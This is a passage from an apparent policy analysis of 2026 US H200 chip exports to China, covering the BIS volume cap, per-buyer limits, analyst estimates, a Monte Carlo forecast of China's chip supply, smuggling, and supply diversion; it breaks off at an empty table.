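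Orders are easy to place when supply is short, and these orders still needed Beijing's approval. Chinese officials were considering a rule that would require buyers to purchase a certain number of domestic chips for each H200. Depending on the ratio, the rule could have capped H200 sales well below the number ordered, because Chinese chips were also scarce.

### What the buyers could pay

ByteDance's budget is more informative than the order total. The company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed the H200, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025. At the module price, that would buy about 530,000 H200s, well below the 750,000 in McGuire's illustration.

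ByteDance's budget grew by only 18%. If Chinese companies raised their combined Nvidia budget of $20 billion to $25 billion a year by the same percentage and spent it all on H200s, they could buy 0.9 million to 1.1 million a year. McGuire cited a Goldman Sachs projection that capital spending by China's large cloud companies would stay largely flat, but he attributed that to the chip shortage. If he was right, budgets would have grown once chips were available, though ByteDance's did not grow by much.

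Investment analysts mostly expected sales on this smaller scale. AllMind, a financial data site, reported a Wells Fargo estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion a year. UBS projected $5 billion to $10 billion a quarter, according to Share Talk's *Nvidia Could Unlock Billions in Revenue if US Approves China H200 Exports*. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), the semiconductor research firm TechInsights put demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unconstrained. It expected Chinese buyers to compete directly with existing customers, which might let Nvidia raise prices enough to recover the 25% surcharge. The lowest estimates TheStreet Pro mentioned were around $2 billion.

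| Forecast or report | Value per year | H200s at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest analyst estimates | $2 billion | 74,000 |
| Wells Fargo | $25–30 billion | 0.9–1.1 million |
| UBS | $20–40 billion | 0.7–1.5 million |
| TechInsights, unconstrained demand | $40–50 billion | 1.5–1.9 million |
| IFP, conservative | $53 billion | 2 million |
| Reported orders | over $54 billion | over 2 million |
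| McGuire | $81 billion | 3 million |
| IFP, baseline | $92 billion | 3.4 million |

The conversion from revenue to chips is rough. *This China Wildcard Could Supercharge Nvidia* (Jain, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expected about $3 billion for every 100,000 H200s, or $30,000 each, which would lower all the analysts' chip counts by a tenth. The analysts were also estimating what Nvidia might earn, and some doubted Chinese demand, including Jefferies, which pointed to China's priority for domestic chips, according to *UBS Asserts Buy Stance on NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (Gupta, 2025). IFP and McGuire were asking what would happen if sales were large, so their higher numbers do not contradict the analysts'. But assuming both governments agreed, 1 million to 2 million chips was a more likely figure for 2026 than 3 million.

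### Volume against conversion

Varying the number of H200s in IFP's model separates the effect of volume from the effect of the unit. All the leads below assume elastic supply and smuggling at IFP's rate.

| H200s sold to China | US lead by TPP | By 8-bit speed | With full use of FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| 700,000 (Nvidia's stock) | 8.2 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
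| 2 million (reported orders) | 5.3 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 3 million (McGuire) | 4.2 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 5.4 million (IFP, aggressive) | 2.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

Measured by 8-bit speed, the American lead falls more than threefold as H200 sales to China rise from 700,000 chips to 5.4 million. Much of that drop comes from the aggressive scenario, since the lead only roughly halves between 700,000 and 3 million. The choice of unit can change the lead almost as much. At 3 million chips, it is 3.0 to 1 without FP4 and 5.5 to 1 with it. The forecast lead is therefore larger with 3 million chips sold and FP4 treated as fully useful than with 2 million sold and FP4 ignored.

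McGuire compares H200s with Huawei chips, and the choice of unit hardly affects his result because TPP and 8-bit speed give nearly the same ratio between them. Correcting for the weaker performance of Huawei's chips in practice would make the imports more important. His result does depend on the volume of imports and on how much Huawei can make.

In January, McGuire calculated in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% compared with domestic chips alone. That implies domestic production equal to only 400,000 H200s, a third of his high case from December and below even his median case. Under the high case, a million H200s would have added about 80%. Later evidence points to about 1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese chipmakers, so the December high case was the better estimate.

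The White House seems to have worked from a far higher estimate of Huawei's production. According to a report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the commerce secretary, the decision took account of estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. If that meant 3 million, they would equal 2.3 million H200s. In IFP's model, the American lead with no exports or smuggling would then be under 6 to 1 instead of 21 to 1, so H200 sales would have much less of a lead to erode. Huawei's actual production in 2026 is 1.2 million to 1.5 million chips of all types, at most half of that 3 million.

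Six months later, in testimony to the Senate in June 2026, Feith (2026) repeated IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States. By then, about 3% would have been more accurate, if American production matched IFP's forecast.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, raised a different objection in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), arguing that China did not need H200s to compete because it already had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity. That share is well above the roughly 15% in Epoch AI's study of large AI systems, and it measures installed capacity, whereas IFP and McGuire forecast additions. But by ChinaTalk's count of the chips in China, 2 million H200s would have more than doubled the stock in one year.

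## The volume cap in the January 2026 rule

Five weeks after President Trump approved H200 sales to China, BIS issued a rule capping them at half the number of chips shipped for use in the United States. Nvidia does not publish its American sales of each chip, so analysts had to estimate how many H200s the cap allows. Their estimates range from about 790,000 to 1 million, at most half of what Chinese companies had ordered.

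### What the rule allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

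The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200, falls just below the TPP limit. The B300 and B30A exceed that limit.

An application that meets the conditions can still be refused, and one that fails them returns to the presumption of denial, which makes a licence unlikely but not impossible. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Egan and Sanders, Center for a New American Security, 2026) calls the rule a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap. Exports therefore depend heavily on how generously officials use their discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

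The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Most H200 licence applications were for use outside China, according to Hawkins and King's *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, so the policy excluded much of the demand. Alibaba, for example, had applied to put H200s in Malaysian data centres. McGuire thought the restriction would protect American cloud companies from competition abroad, but would also ensure that every exported chip ended up inside China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS tightened its rules on sales to third-party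 data centres abroad in November 2026.

### Certifications, testing and the tariff

An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. It must also certify that the chips are not for military use, and describe how the Chinese buyer will guard them and screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass models trained on the chips to users not listed in the application unless BIS agrees.

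BIS would struggle to enforce the conditions on use. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that an H200 has no "kill-switch" and that the threat of refusing further sales would do little to deter a company that already has all the chips it needs. CNAS adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. The volume cap is easier to enforce because it depends on Nvidia's shipments, and BIS can check Nvidia's records before issuing a licence.

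An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first have to enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January. The tariff gives the government the share of sales it had announced in December. CNAS suggests that routing the chips through the United States may be a way to avoid the constitutional restrictions on taxing exports. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive a legal challenge, though Nvidia and AMD have little reason to bring one.

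The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for large American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses from its tariff. It also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, based on a million H200s at $27,000 each.

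The tariff applies to two narrow performance bands. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4.5 and 5 terabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second includes the MI325X. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives both chips as examples. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside the first band. BIS could license H100s under the rule, but the government would collect no tariff on them. Analysts took this as a sign that officials would approve only the H200 and the MI325X.

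### From a percentage to a number

The operative paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires the exporter to supply evidence that its sales of a chip to China and Macau, measured by total TPP, "will be no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to customers" for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

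BIS applies the cap to each chip model separately, so measuring it in TPP gives the same answer as counting chips, and American purchases of Blackwells do not raise the cap on H200s. Chips that an American company installs in Europe do not raise the cap either. The cap for a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would be zero.

CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It judged that about 2 million of them were H200s, based on when Nvidia began shipping the newer chip. For the American share, it used Epoch AI's study of large AI systems, which put 74.4% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 11.5% in other countries outside China. Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China, so CNAS left China out and took the American share of the rest. That gives 87%, which it rounded to 85%:

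*2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000*

AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to 97,000 H200s. By the same calculation, China could buy MI325Xs equivalent to about 41,000 H200s, bringing the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS estimated that the total would reach 2.3 million if officials licensed every eligible chip, with H100s adding nearly 1 million and AMD's other chips about 430,000. In that case, the cap would be higher than the reported orders.

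| Estimate | H200s sold | Share counted as American | Cap on H200s | With other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 | 890,000 with MI325Xs; 2.3 million with all eligible chips |
| IFP | 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 | 817,000 with MI325Xs, possibly up to 1 million |
| McGuire | 2 million | 100% | 1 million | 2 million with H100s |

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) uses the same Epoch AI sales data, but its estimate is lower because it assumes that 75% of the H200s went to American users. With an 85% share, its slightly higher sales figure would give about 890,000 H200s, not counting AMD chips. The 75% appears to be the American share of a world total that includes China, as in IFP's B30A scenarios, so the CNAS figure is better for chips that China could not buy. IFP extended its range to 1 million in case sales or the American share were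 higher than it assumed.

McGuire arrived at the figure of 1 million H200s by counting all 2 million as American sales, whereas CNAS counts them as worldwide sales. On the same assumption, he added that the rule might allow another million H100s.

The number of H200s among the 4.3 million chips is the least certain input, though all three roughly agree on it. At the CNAS share, the cap would be about 730,000 if H200s made up 40% of those chips and 1.1 million if they made up 60%. Nvidia has to give BIS the actual number with each application, so officials know the cap more precisely than any of these analysts.

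IAPS took its starting figure of 900,000 from CNAS and expected the cap to rise by 150,000 a quarter before levelling off. That would require American customers to buy another 300,000 H200s every quarter. According to IFP, worldwide sales of H100s and H200s together had fallen from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American use, they would have raised the cap by less than 12,000. IAPS had extrapolated from Nvidia's production in 2024, but the cap was already close to its final level when BIS published the rule.

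Hawkins and King reported that the administration had earlier set a similar upper bound of 1 million chips, far below what Nvidia had proposed. According to a November 2026 Reuters headline listed by CFR (McGuire's think tank), a House committee said the US had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips over six months.

In IFP's December model, 890,000 H200s would reduce the American lead in chips made in 2026 from 9.8:1 to about 5.9:1. These ratios compare 8-bit speed, with elastic supply and smuggling at IFP's rate. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have reduced the lead to 3.9:1. The cap therefore preserves a good part of the lead, but only if officials do not also license H100s and AMD's older chips. If they licensed the full 2.3 million chips, the lead would be 3.6:1.

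### 250 percent of what?

McGuire's estimate of a 250% increase from a million H200s is relative to a single year of Chinese production, which McGuire puts at 400,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS gives almost the same figure, 390,000, and shows its calculation.

CNAS averaged two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Chinese production of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and since a 910C has 76% of the H200's TPP, that equals about 228,000 H200s. Bloomberg expected Huawei to make 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds. CNAS assumed that a 910D would match an H100, which brings Bloomberg's total to the equivalent of about 556,000 H200s. The average of the two is 392,000.

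The higher forecast is 2.4 times the lower one, and they do not cover the same companies. CNAS treats the SemiAnalysis figure as all of China's production, because it assumes Huawei would use all the available high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg's figure is for Huawei alone. The average therefore leaves out some of what other Chinese chipmakers produce.

Other groups picked different points in this range. IFP wrote that the permitted exports would be about four times what China could make itself, which fits only the lower forecast. IAPS described 900,000 chips as about two years of Chinese production, but at the 227,400 to 606,400 H200-equivalents a year it cites, they would equal about one and a half to four years of production.

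All of these estimates are well below the roughly 1 million H200-equivalents that later evidence suggests, including the work of Epoch AI on Huawei. The same 890,000 chips look very different against each baseline:

| Baseline | H200-equivalents | 890,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production in 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast | 228,000 | 390% |
| Average used by CNAS | 390,000 | 230% |
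| Bloomberg forecast | 556,000 | 160% |
| Production suggested by later evidence | about 1 million | about 90% |
| Computing power inside China, end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 49% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 31% |

The last two rows use the counts by ChinaTalk.

Other authors can easily obscure the baseline when they repeat the percentage. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026) puts the cap at 890,000 chips and the rise in China's "total processing power" at over 250%, relative to a projected baseline for 2026. By the CNAS production figure, 890,000 chips would add about 230%, and it would take a million to add 250%. The chips would add about half to the computing power already in China, a very large increase from one chip model in one year, but the paper's wording suggests that the total would rise to three and a half times its previous level.

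CNAS also wrote that the permitted exports would nearly equal all the computing power OpenAI had deployed worldwide, based on an Epoch AI estimate for October 2025. IFP estimated OpenAI's computing power at about 2 million H200-equivalents by the end of 2025, measured by TPP. By that estimate, the exports would be less than half of OpenAI's total.

### A limit for each buyer

According to Hawkins and King, officials were considering a second limit in March 2026 of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, and MI325Xs would count toward the same total. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than twice that number. ByteDance's planned Nvidia budget for the year would have paid for about seven times the limit.

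The cap of 75,000 H200s limits how much computing power one company can put in one place. A data centre with that many chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, while OpenAI was planning several sites of at least a gigawatt. IAPS calculated that DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s, nearly four times the cap, to match xAI's Colossus 2 as of March 2026. But the cap is less effective if companies share chips or add them to those they already own. CNAS also warns that buyers can easily redirect chips once they are in China.

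Whether the limit also reduces total exports depends on the number of buyers. Most applications in March came from a few large companies, which together could have received only a few hundred thousand chips. Reaching 890,000 chips would take 12 buyers, nearly all purchasing the maximum.

By May the licences included the limit. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s, so ten customers could buy 750,000. The customers included distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn as well as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. If chips from a distributor did not count toward the final customer's allowance, a large company could get more than 75,000. In July, Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* named two more companies cleared for H200s and one cleared for AMD chips. At 75,000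 each, 13 buyers could receive 975,000 chips, slightly more than the CNAS estimate of the overall cap, so the limit for each buyer no longer did much to restrict the total.

### The same formula for Blackwell

McGuire was more worried about the precedent than about the H200 itself. He estimated that if officials applied the same formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, Nvidia could sell China 2.5 million GB300s, the version of the B300 for Nvidia's large racks. That would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000% compared with Chinese chips alone. Such sales would require a new rule, because the B300's TPP is nearly three times the current limit, but IAPS notes that no law prevents BIS from making one.

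This percentage depends on its baseline as much as the 250% does. By TPP, 2.5 million GB300s equal about 9.5 million H200s. McGuire's December projections for Huawei's 2027 output equaled about 1 million H200s in his median case and 2 million in his high case, so the increase would be about 950% over the median case or 475% over the high case. By 8-bit speed, the GB300s equal only about 6 million H200s, and the increases would be 600% and 300%. Even that lower figure is more than three times all the computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

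The formula is so much more generous for Blackwell because American companies have bought far more of those chips. The H200 cap barely grows, so CNAS expects the American lead to widen again if exports stay fixed while American computing power keeps roughly tripling each year, as it has historically. If Washington instead approved each new generation in turn, the lead would depend mainly on the delay. If China could always buy half as much computing power as the United States had owned a year earlier, and American computing power tripled each year, the American lead would settle at 6 to 1, leaving aside China's own chips. It would be 18 to 1 with a two-year delay and 2 to 1 with no delay.

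## A probabilistic forecast across all supply routes

The volume cap limits only licensed exports, and it doesn't show how many chips China would get. In early 2026 Erich Grunewald, who had studied chip smuggling, estimated how many chips China would acquire that year through all routes. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000.

IFP expected American companies to gain 5.17 million B300-equivalents from chips made in 2026. Grunewald's central estimate implies an American lead of about 16 to 1 by that figure, and his range implies a lead between 9 to 1 and 34 to 1. He calculated that 320,000 B300s could train about six models the size of Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, at the same time. But the campus that Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would alone hold more than 300,000. Grunewald called his estimates "quite rough".

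### How Monte Carlo simulation works

Grunewald used Monte Carlo simulation to combine his uncertain inputs. This method, which ChinaTalk also used for smuggled and rented chips, repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. It dates to the 1940s, according to the US EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997).

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how many working chips a factory can make. Each chip needs eight stacks of memory. The forecaster thinks the factory will get between 2 million and 7 million stacks, and that between 60% and 90% of the assembled chips will work. These ranges are invented for the example. A computer picks a random value from each range, say 3 million stacks and 80%, and calculates 300,000 working chips. On the next run it might pick 6 million and 65%, which gives 487,500.

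After 10,000 runs, the simulation sorts the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the median. The 500th and 9,500th results mark the ends of a 90% range, with 5% of the results below it and 5% above.

The forecaster also has to decide how likely each value within a range is, which can matter as much as the range itself. The EPA warns that readers may mistake distributions based on expert opinion for ones based on hard data unless the analyst explicitly distinguishes them. This warning applies to Grunewald's forecast because a judgement about two governments determines its largest input.

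### The four routes

Grunewald gave his results in B300-equivalents. The right-hand column converts them into more familiar chips by TPP, the measure that his figures match.

| Route | B300-equivalents in 2026 | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 230,000 (90% range 0–300,000) | 870,000 H200s |
| Huawei chips made in China | 40,000 | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Smuggled chips | 20,000 | 76,000 H100s |
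| Huawei chips made abroad | 2,000 | 10,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Total | 320,000 (90% range 150,000–600,000) | 1.2 million H100s |

The chips made abroad are those Huawei obtains illegally through companies acting on its behalf, as it did with dies from TSMC.

The four routes add up to 292,000, not 320,000. This may not be an error, because medians don't add up the way means do when a few very high outcomes pull the mean above the median. The same effect probably explains why Grunewald summarised his forecast as about 60% H200s and 25% Huawei chips made in China, while the figures in the table give 72% and 13%. His percentages are consistent with the table if they come from means, in which case the mean for Huawei's Chinese production would be around 90,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the central figure.

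The total rises to 670,000 B300-equivalents when measured by memory bandwidth, because an H200 has 60% of a B300's bandwidth but only 26% of its TPP. When measured by 8-bit speed, the central figures for the four routes add up to about 460,000. The range of 150,000 to 600,000 covers uncertainty about the number of chips but not about which measure to use.

### Seventy percent on the cap

Grunewald divided the possibilities for legal imports into three cases. He gave a 70% chance to exports reaching the cap, using CNAS's figure of 890,000 H200-equivalents. He gave a 20% chance to a range from zero to 2.3 million, with every value equally likely. The upper end is CNAS's total if officials licensed every eligible chip. He gave the remaining 10% to imports near zero.

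The middle of the range from zero to 2.3 million is 1.15 million, so the mean is

*0.70 × 890,000 + 0.20 × 1,150,000 + 0.10 × 0 ≈ 850,000*

or about 225,000 B300-equivalents. The cap case alone supplies almost three-quarters of it.

Some outcomes in the 20% case also exceed the cap. Altogether, Grunewald's distribution gives about an 82% chance that China would import at least 890,000 H200-equivalents during 2026. For that to happen, Washington had to issue the licences, Beijing had to let the chips in, companies had to order them, and Nvidia had to deliver them by year-end. If those four conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 95% to give 82% overall.

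Supply was probably the smallest obstacle to reaching the cap. Nvidia already had 700,000 H200s in stock, so it needed fewer than 200,000 more. Going far beyond the cap would have been much harder. CNAS reported that TSMC's chief executive had described its most advanced capacity as about three times short of demand, and that SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had sold its entire output through 2026. The top of the range, 2.3 million, therefore looks unlikely to have been reached even if officials had been willing to license that many.

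Beijing was the larger obstacle. According to CNAS, by mid-January Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter China, while officials were telling technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The government was also reportedly discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. CNAS compared this with China's 2021 controls on fertiliser exports, which were easy to tighten or relax because they relied on customs inspections instead of a published ban. A 10% probability was low for a policy that customs officers were reportedly already applying, although Beijing could have been holding the chips back as leverage before a summit with Trump planned for April, in which case large imports might have followed.

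The table shows what happens if the chance of near-zero imports is higher and the other two cases shrink in proportion.

| Chance of near-zero imports | Mean, in H200-equivalents | Mean, in B300-equivalents | Chance of reaching the cap or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Grunewald) | 850,000 | 225,000 | 82% |
| 30% | 660,000 | 175,000 | 64% |
| 50% | 470,000 | 125,000 | 46% |
| 70% | 280,000 | 75,000 | 27% |

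At 50%, the mean falls by almost half, and the median falls from 890,000 to almost nothing because half the outcomes are near zero. China would probably get either very few H200s or close to a million, so a single central estimate for the total would describe an outcome that hardly ever occurs in the simulation. Two separate estimates, one for each decision Beijing might make, would be clearer.

### Two ranges that look too narrow

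The published range for legal imports, 0 to 300,000 B300-equivalents, contains 90% of the outcomes in this distribution, but nearly all of the remaining outcomes lie above it. A 90% range usually excludes 5% of outcomes at each end, which here would raise the upper bound to about 455,000.

The lower end of the range for the total, 150,000, seems too high given Grunewald's own probabilities. Legal imports are near zero in 10% of the simulations and nearly as low in some outcomes of the 20% case. When they are near zero, the central figures for the other three routes add up to only about 60,000. More than 5% of the totals should therefore fall below 150,000, so the risk that China would acquire very little was larger than the headline range suggests.

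### Dies, yields and memory

For Huawei's production, Grunewald modelled the parts that go into an Ascend chip. Each 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Some dies come out of the factory with defects, and some chips fail when Huawei's suppliers join the parts together. The share that works at each stage is called the yield. In simplified form, the number of finished chips is

*the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8), × packaging yield*

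Because the formula takes the smaller number, extra dies are useless if memory runs out first. Patel and colleagues forecast a surplus of dies for 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, far more chips than Huawei had the memory to finish. A higher die yield at SMIC would only have left more dies unused.

The memory supply therefore determines the result, and Grunewald had two very different estimates of it for 2026. The lower one, 2 million stacks, came from Patel and colleagues, and the higher one was 7 million. Before any packaging losses, they work out as follows:

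| HBM stacks | Ascend 910Cs | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| 7 million | 875,000 | 175,000 |

The difference of 125,000 B300-equivalents is equivalent to 470,000 H200s, or more than half the cap. Grunewald's central figure of 40,000 is close to the lower estimate, allowing for some packaging losses.

A gap this large is unsurprising because CXMT, China's main memory maker, was only starting to make HBM. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could produce tens of millions of stacks with less than half its capacity, but it first had to install the tools to convert its ordinary memory lines. Starting a few months earlier or later could change a single year's output severalfold. Memory matters most if Beijing blocks the H200, because Huawei would then supply most of the chips China gets.

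The formula also assumes that every chip needs eight stacks of HBM. Huawei later planned to build about half of its 2026 chips without HBM, which is one reason its production now looks several times higher than Grunewald's central figure. Drawing more random values for yields and memory could not have revealed this possibility, because every simulated chip would still have needed HBM. The EPA distinguishes errors in a model's structure from uncertainty about its inputs, and recommends trying alternative structures. For Grunewald's forecast, that would have meant adding a version in which Huawei could use slower memory.

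### What probabilities add to scenarios

IFP attached no probabilities to its H200 scenarios, so they don't combine into an overall estimate. Grunewald's cases do, and his forecast also includes imports, domestic production and smuggling in the same calculation. Doubling his smuggling estimate would add 20,000 B300-equivalents, while losing the H200s would remove more than 200,000.

Testing his probabilities takes more than one year of results. If China imported almost no H200s in 2026, that alone would not prove his forecast unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It would still count more against a forecaster who gave that outcome a 10% chance than against one who gave it 50%. A series of annual forecasts would show whether he was consistently overconfident.

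Readers can also replace an assumption they disagree with. Someone who knows more about Chinese politics than about chip factories can change the 10% and keep the rest of the model.

### Smuggling as a share of other supply

Grunewald estimated smuggling as a fixed share of what China gets by other routes. The share comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS study he wrote with Tim Fist. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. For inference, their central estimate was 6%. The smuggling estimate for 2026, 20,000 B300-equivalents, is about 7% of the other three routes combined.

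With a fixed share, smuggling rises and falls with legal imports. At 7%, smugglers would bring in about 3,000 B300-equivalents if China imported no H200s, and about 47,000 if it imported 2.3 million. But a company that can buy good chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, when Washington was blocking even the H20. According to Epoch AI, grey-market demand appeared to fall at first when Washington lifted that restriction. Grunewald conceded that the fixed share was a weak point.

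The share is also from 2024, which is a poor match for 2026. In 2024, Chinese companies could legally buy the H20, and Huawei was still receiving dies from TSMC. The CNAS study warned that smuggled chips might make up a much larger share of the total from 2025 onward, as both supplies came under pressure. Epoch AI later estimated smuggling in 2025 alone at 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 127,000 B300-equivalents by TPP, six times Grunewald's figure for 2026.

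If smuggling had continued at that rate while Beijing kept out the H200, China would have acquired about 170,000 B300-equivalents, using Grunewald's central figures for Huawei. The fixed-share assumption gives only 45,000. A better model would let smuggling increase when legal imports fall. Gains in one route would then partly offset losses in the other, and the total would vary less.

EPA asks analysts to report such dependencies and test how much they affect the result, particularly when the extremes matter. Epoch AI accounted for one in its smuggling model, which divided 2025 into three periods. Independent draws for each period would have partly cancelled out and made the range for the year too narrow, so it added a random factor that moved all three estimates in the same direction.

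### Rented chips

Grunewald left out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the companies don't own them. He noted, citing SemiAnalysis, that ByteDance was Oracle's biggest customer and that their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At that size, it would have more computing power than all the legal imports in his central estimate.

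Chinese companies train models on rented chips as well as their own, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that providers can cut off access to the rented ones.

Rented cloud capacity would have been difficult to add to the simulation as a fifth route, because outsiders know so little about how much Chinese companies rent. As far as King knew, cloud companies don't report the amount even to the US government. These rentals have no limit per customer, even for Blackwell chips. Any realistic range would have been so wide that it could easily have exceeded the uncertainty about the H200. Grunewald's total is therefore a better estimate of the computing power China would still have if it lost access to foreign clouds than of what its companies could use in 2026.

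## Whether exported chips add to the total or displace others

The forecasts add exported chips to the computing power China would otherwise have had. This is correct only if the exports don't replace Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The forecasts also require an assumption about whether exports to China leave fewer chips for other customers. For the H200, that depends on whether the chips were already in stock.

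### Old stock and new production

The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that they are not diverting supply from American customers, but it gives BIS no method for checking. Under a test that IFP proposed in March, selling a chip from stock counts as diversion if at least one American customer would have bought it at the price offered to China. Making a new chip counts as diversion if it uses a scarce input that would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

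The evidence is mixed on whether the existing stock of H200s would have been used without exports to China. Nvidia had 700,000 of them at the end of 2025, and sales outside China had almost stopped. But the H200s already in data centres were fully used, and their median rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. At $4.00 an hour, a chip would earn back the $27,000 price offered to China in a little over nine months, ignoring idle time and the cost of the server and electricity. American companies may still have preferred to keep their limited power and floor space for Blackwells.

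Online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000 for an H200, so $27,000 would have been a discount for a small buyer. Industry sources told IFP that some customers paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000. If large companies could buy at that price and still left 700,000 chips unsold, selling the stock to China probably deprived them of very little. IFP found only weak public evidence of diversion from stock, and wanted BIS to ask Nvidia for its orders and prices.

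It was far more confident about new production, because all three main inputs were scarce:

- **Wafers.** TSMC makes the H200's processor with an older technology than the newest chips use, but the production lines share 85–90% of their tools. TSMC was converting older lines to the newer technology, and continued H200 production could delay that.
- **HBM.** All three large suppliers had sold their entire 2026 output. Micron, one of the three, expected to meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.
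- **Packaging.** TSMC's lines were full until at least the middle of 2026, and Nvidia had reserved more than half of the year's expected output.

Nvidia's production decisions are the most direct evidence. It had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval and shifted the capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. Later that month, Huang said H200 production was restarting. If IFP is right about the shortages, an exporter could truthfully make the rule's certification only for chips already in stock.

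### What 100,000 new H200s cost other customers

The H200 uses six stacks of HBM. The B200, an early Blackwell chip, uses eight stacks of exactly the same kind, so Nvidia can move them from one chip to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. IFP assumes that the supply of these stacks is fixed:

*100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s*

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 1,979 trillion. The computing power lost, divided by the computing power China gains, is therefore

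*(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7*

China gains 100,000 H100-equivalents, while other customers wait for about 170,000, or 1.7 times as many. The ratio of delayed to gained capacity is about 1.25 if measured by memory bandwidth, and 3.4 if the delayed B200s would have run in FP4.

IFP calls these figures maximums. They would be lower if the scarce input were something other than memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes Blackwell as two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks, while the H200 has one die. If the dies are about the same size, 100,000 H200s use up the dies for only 50,000 B200s.

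| The only scarce input | B200s delayed by 100,000 new H200s | Computing power lost for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
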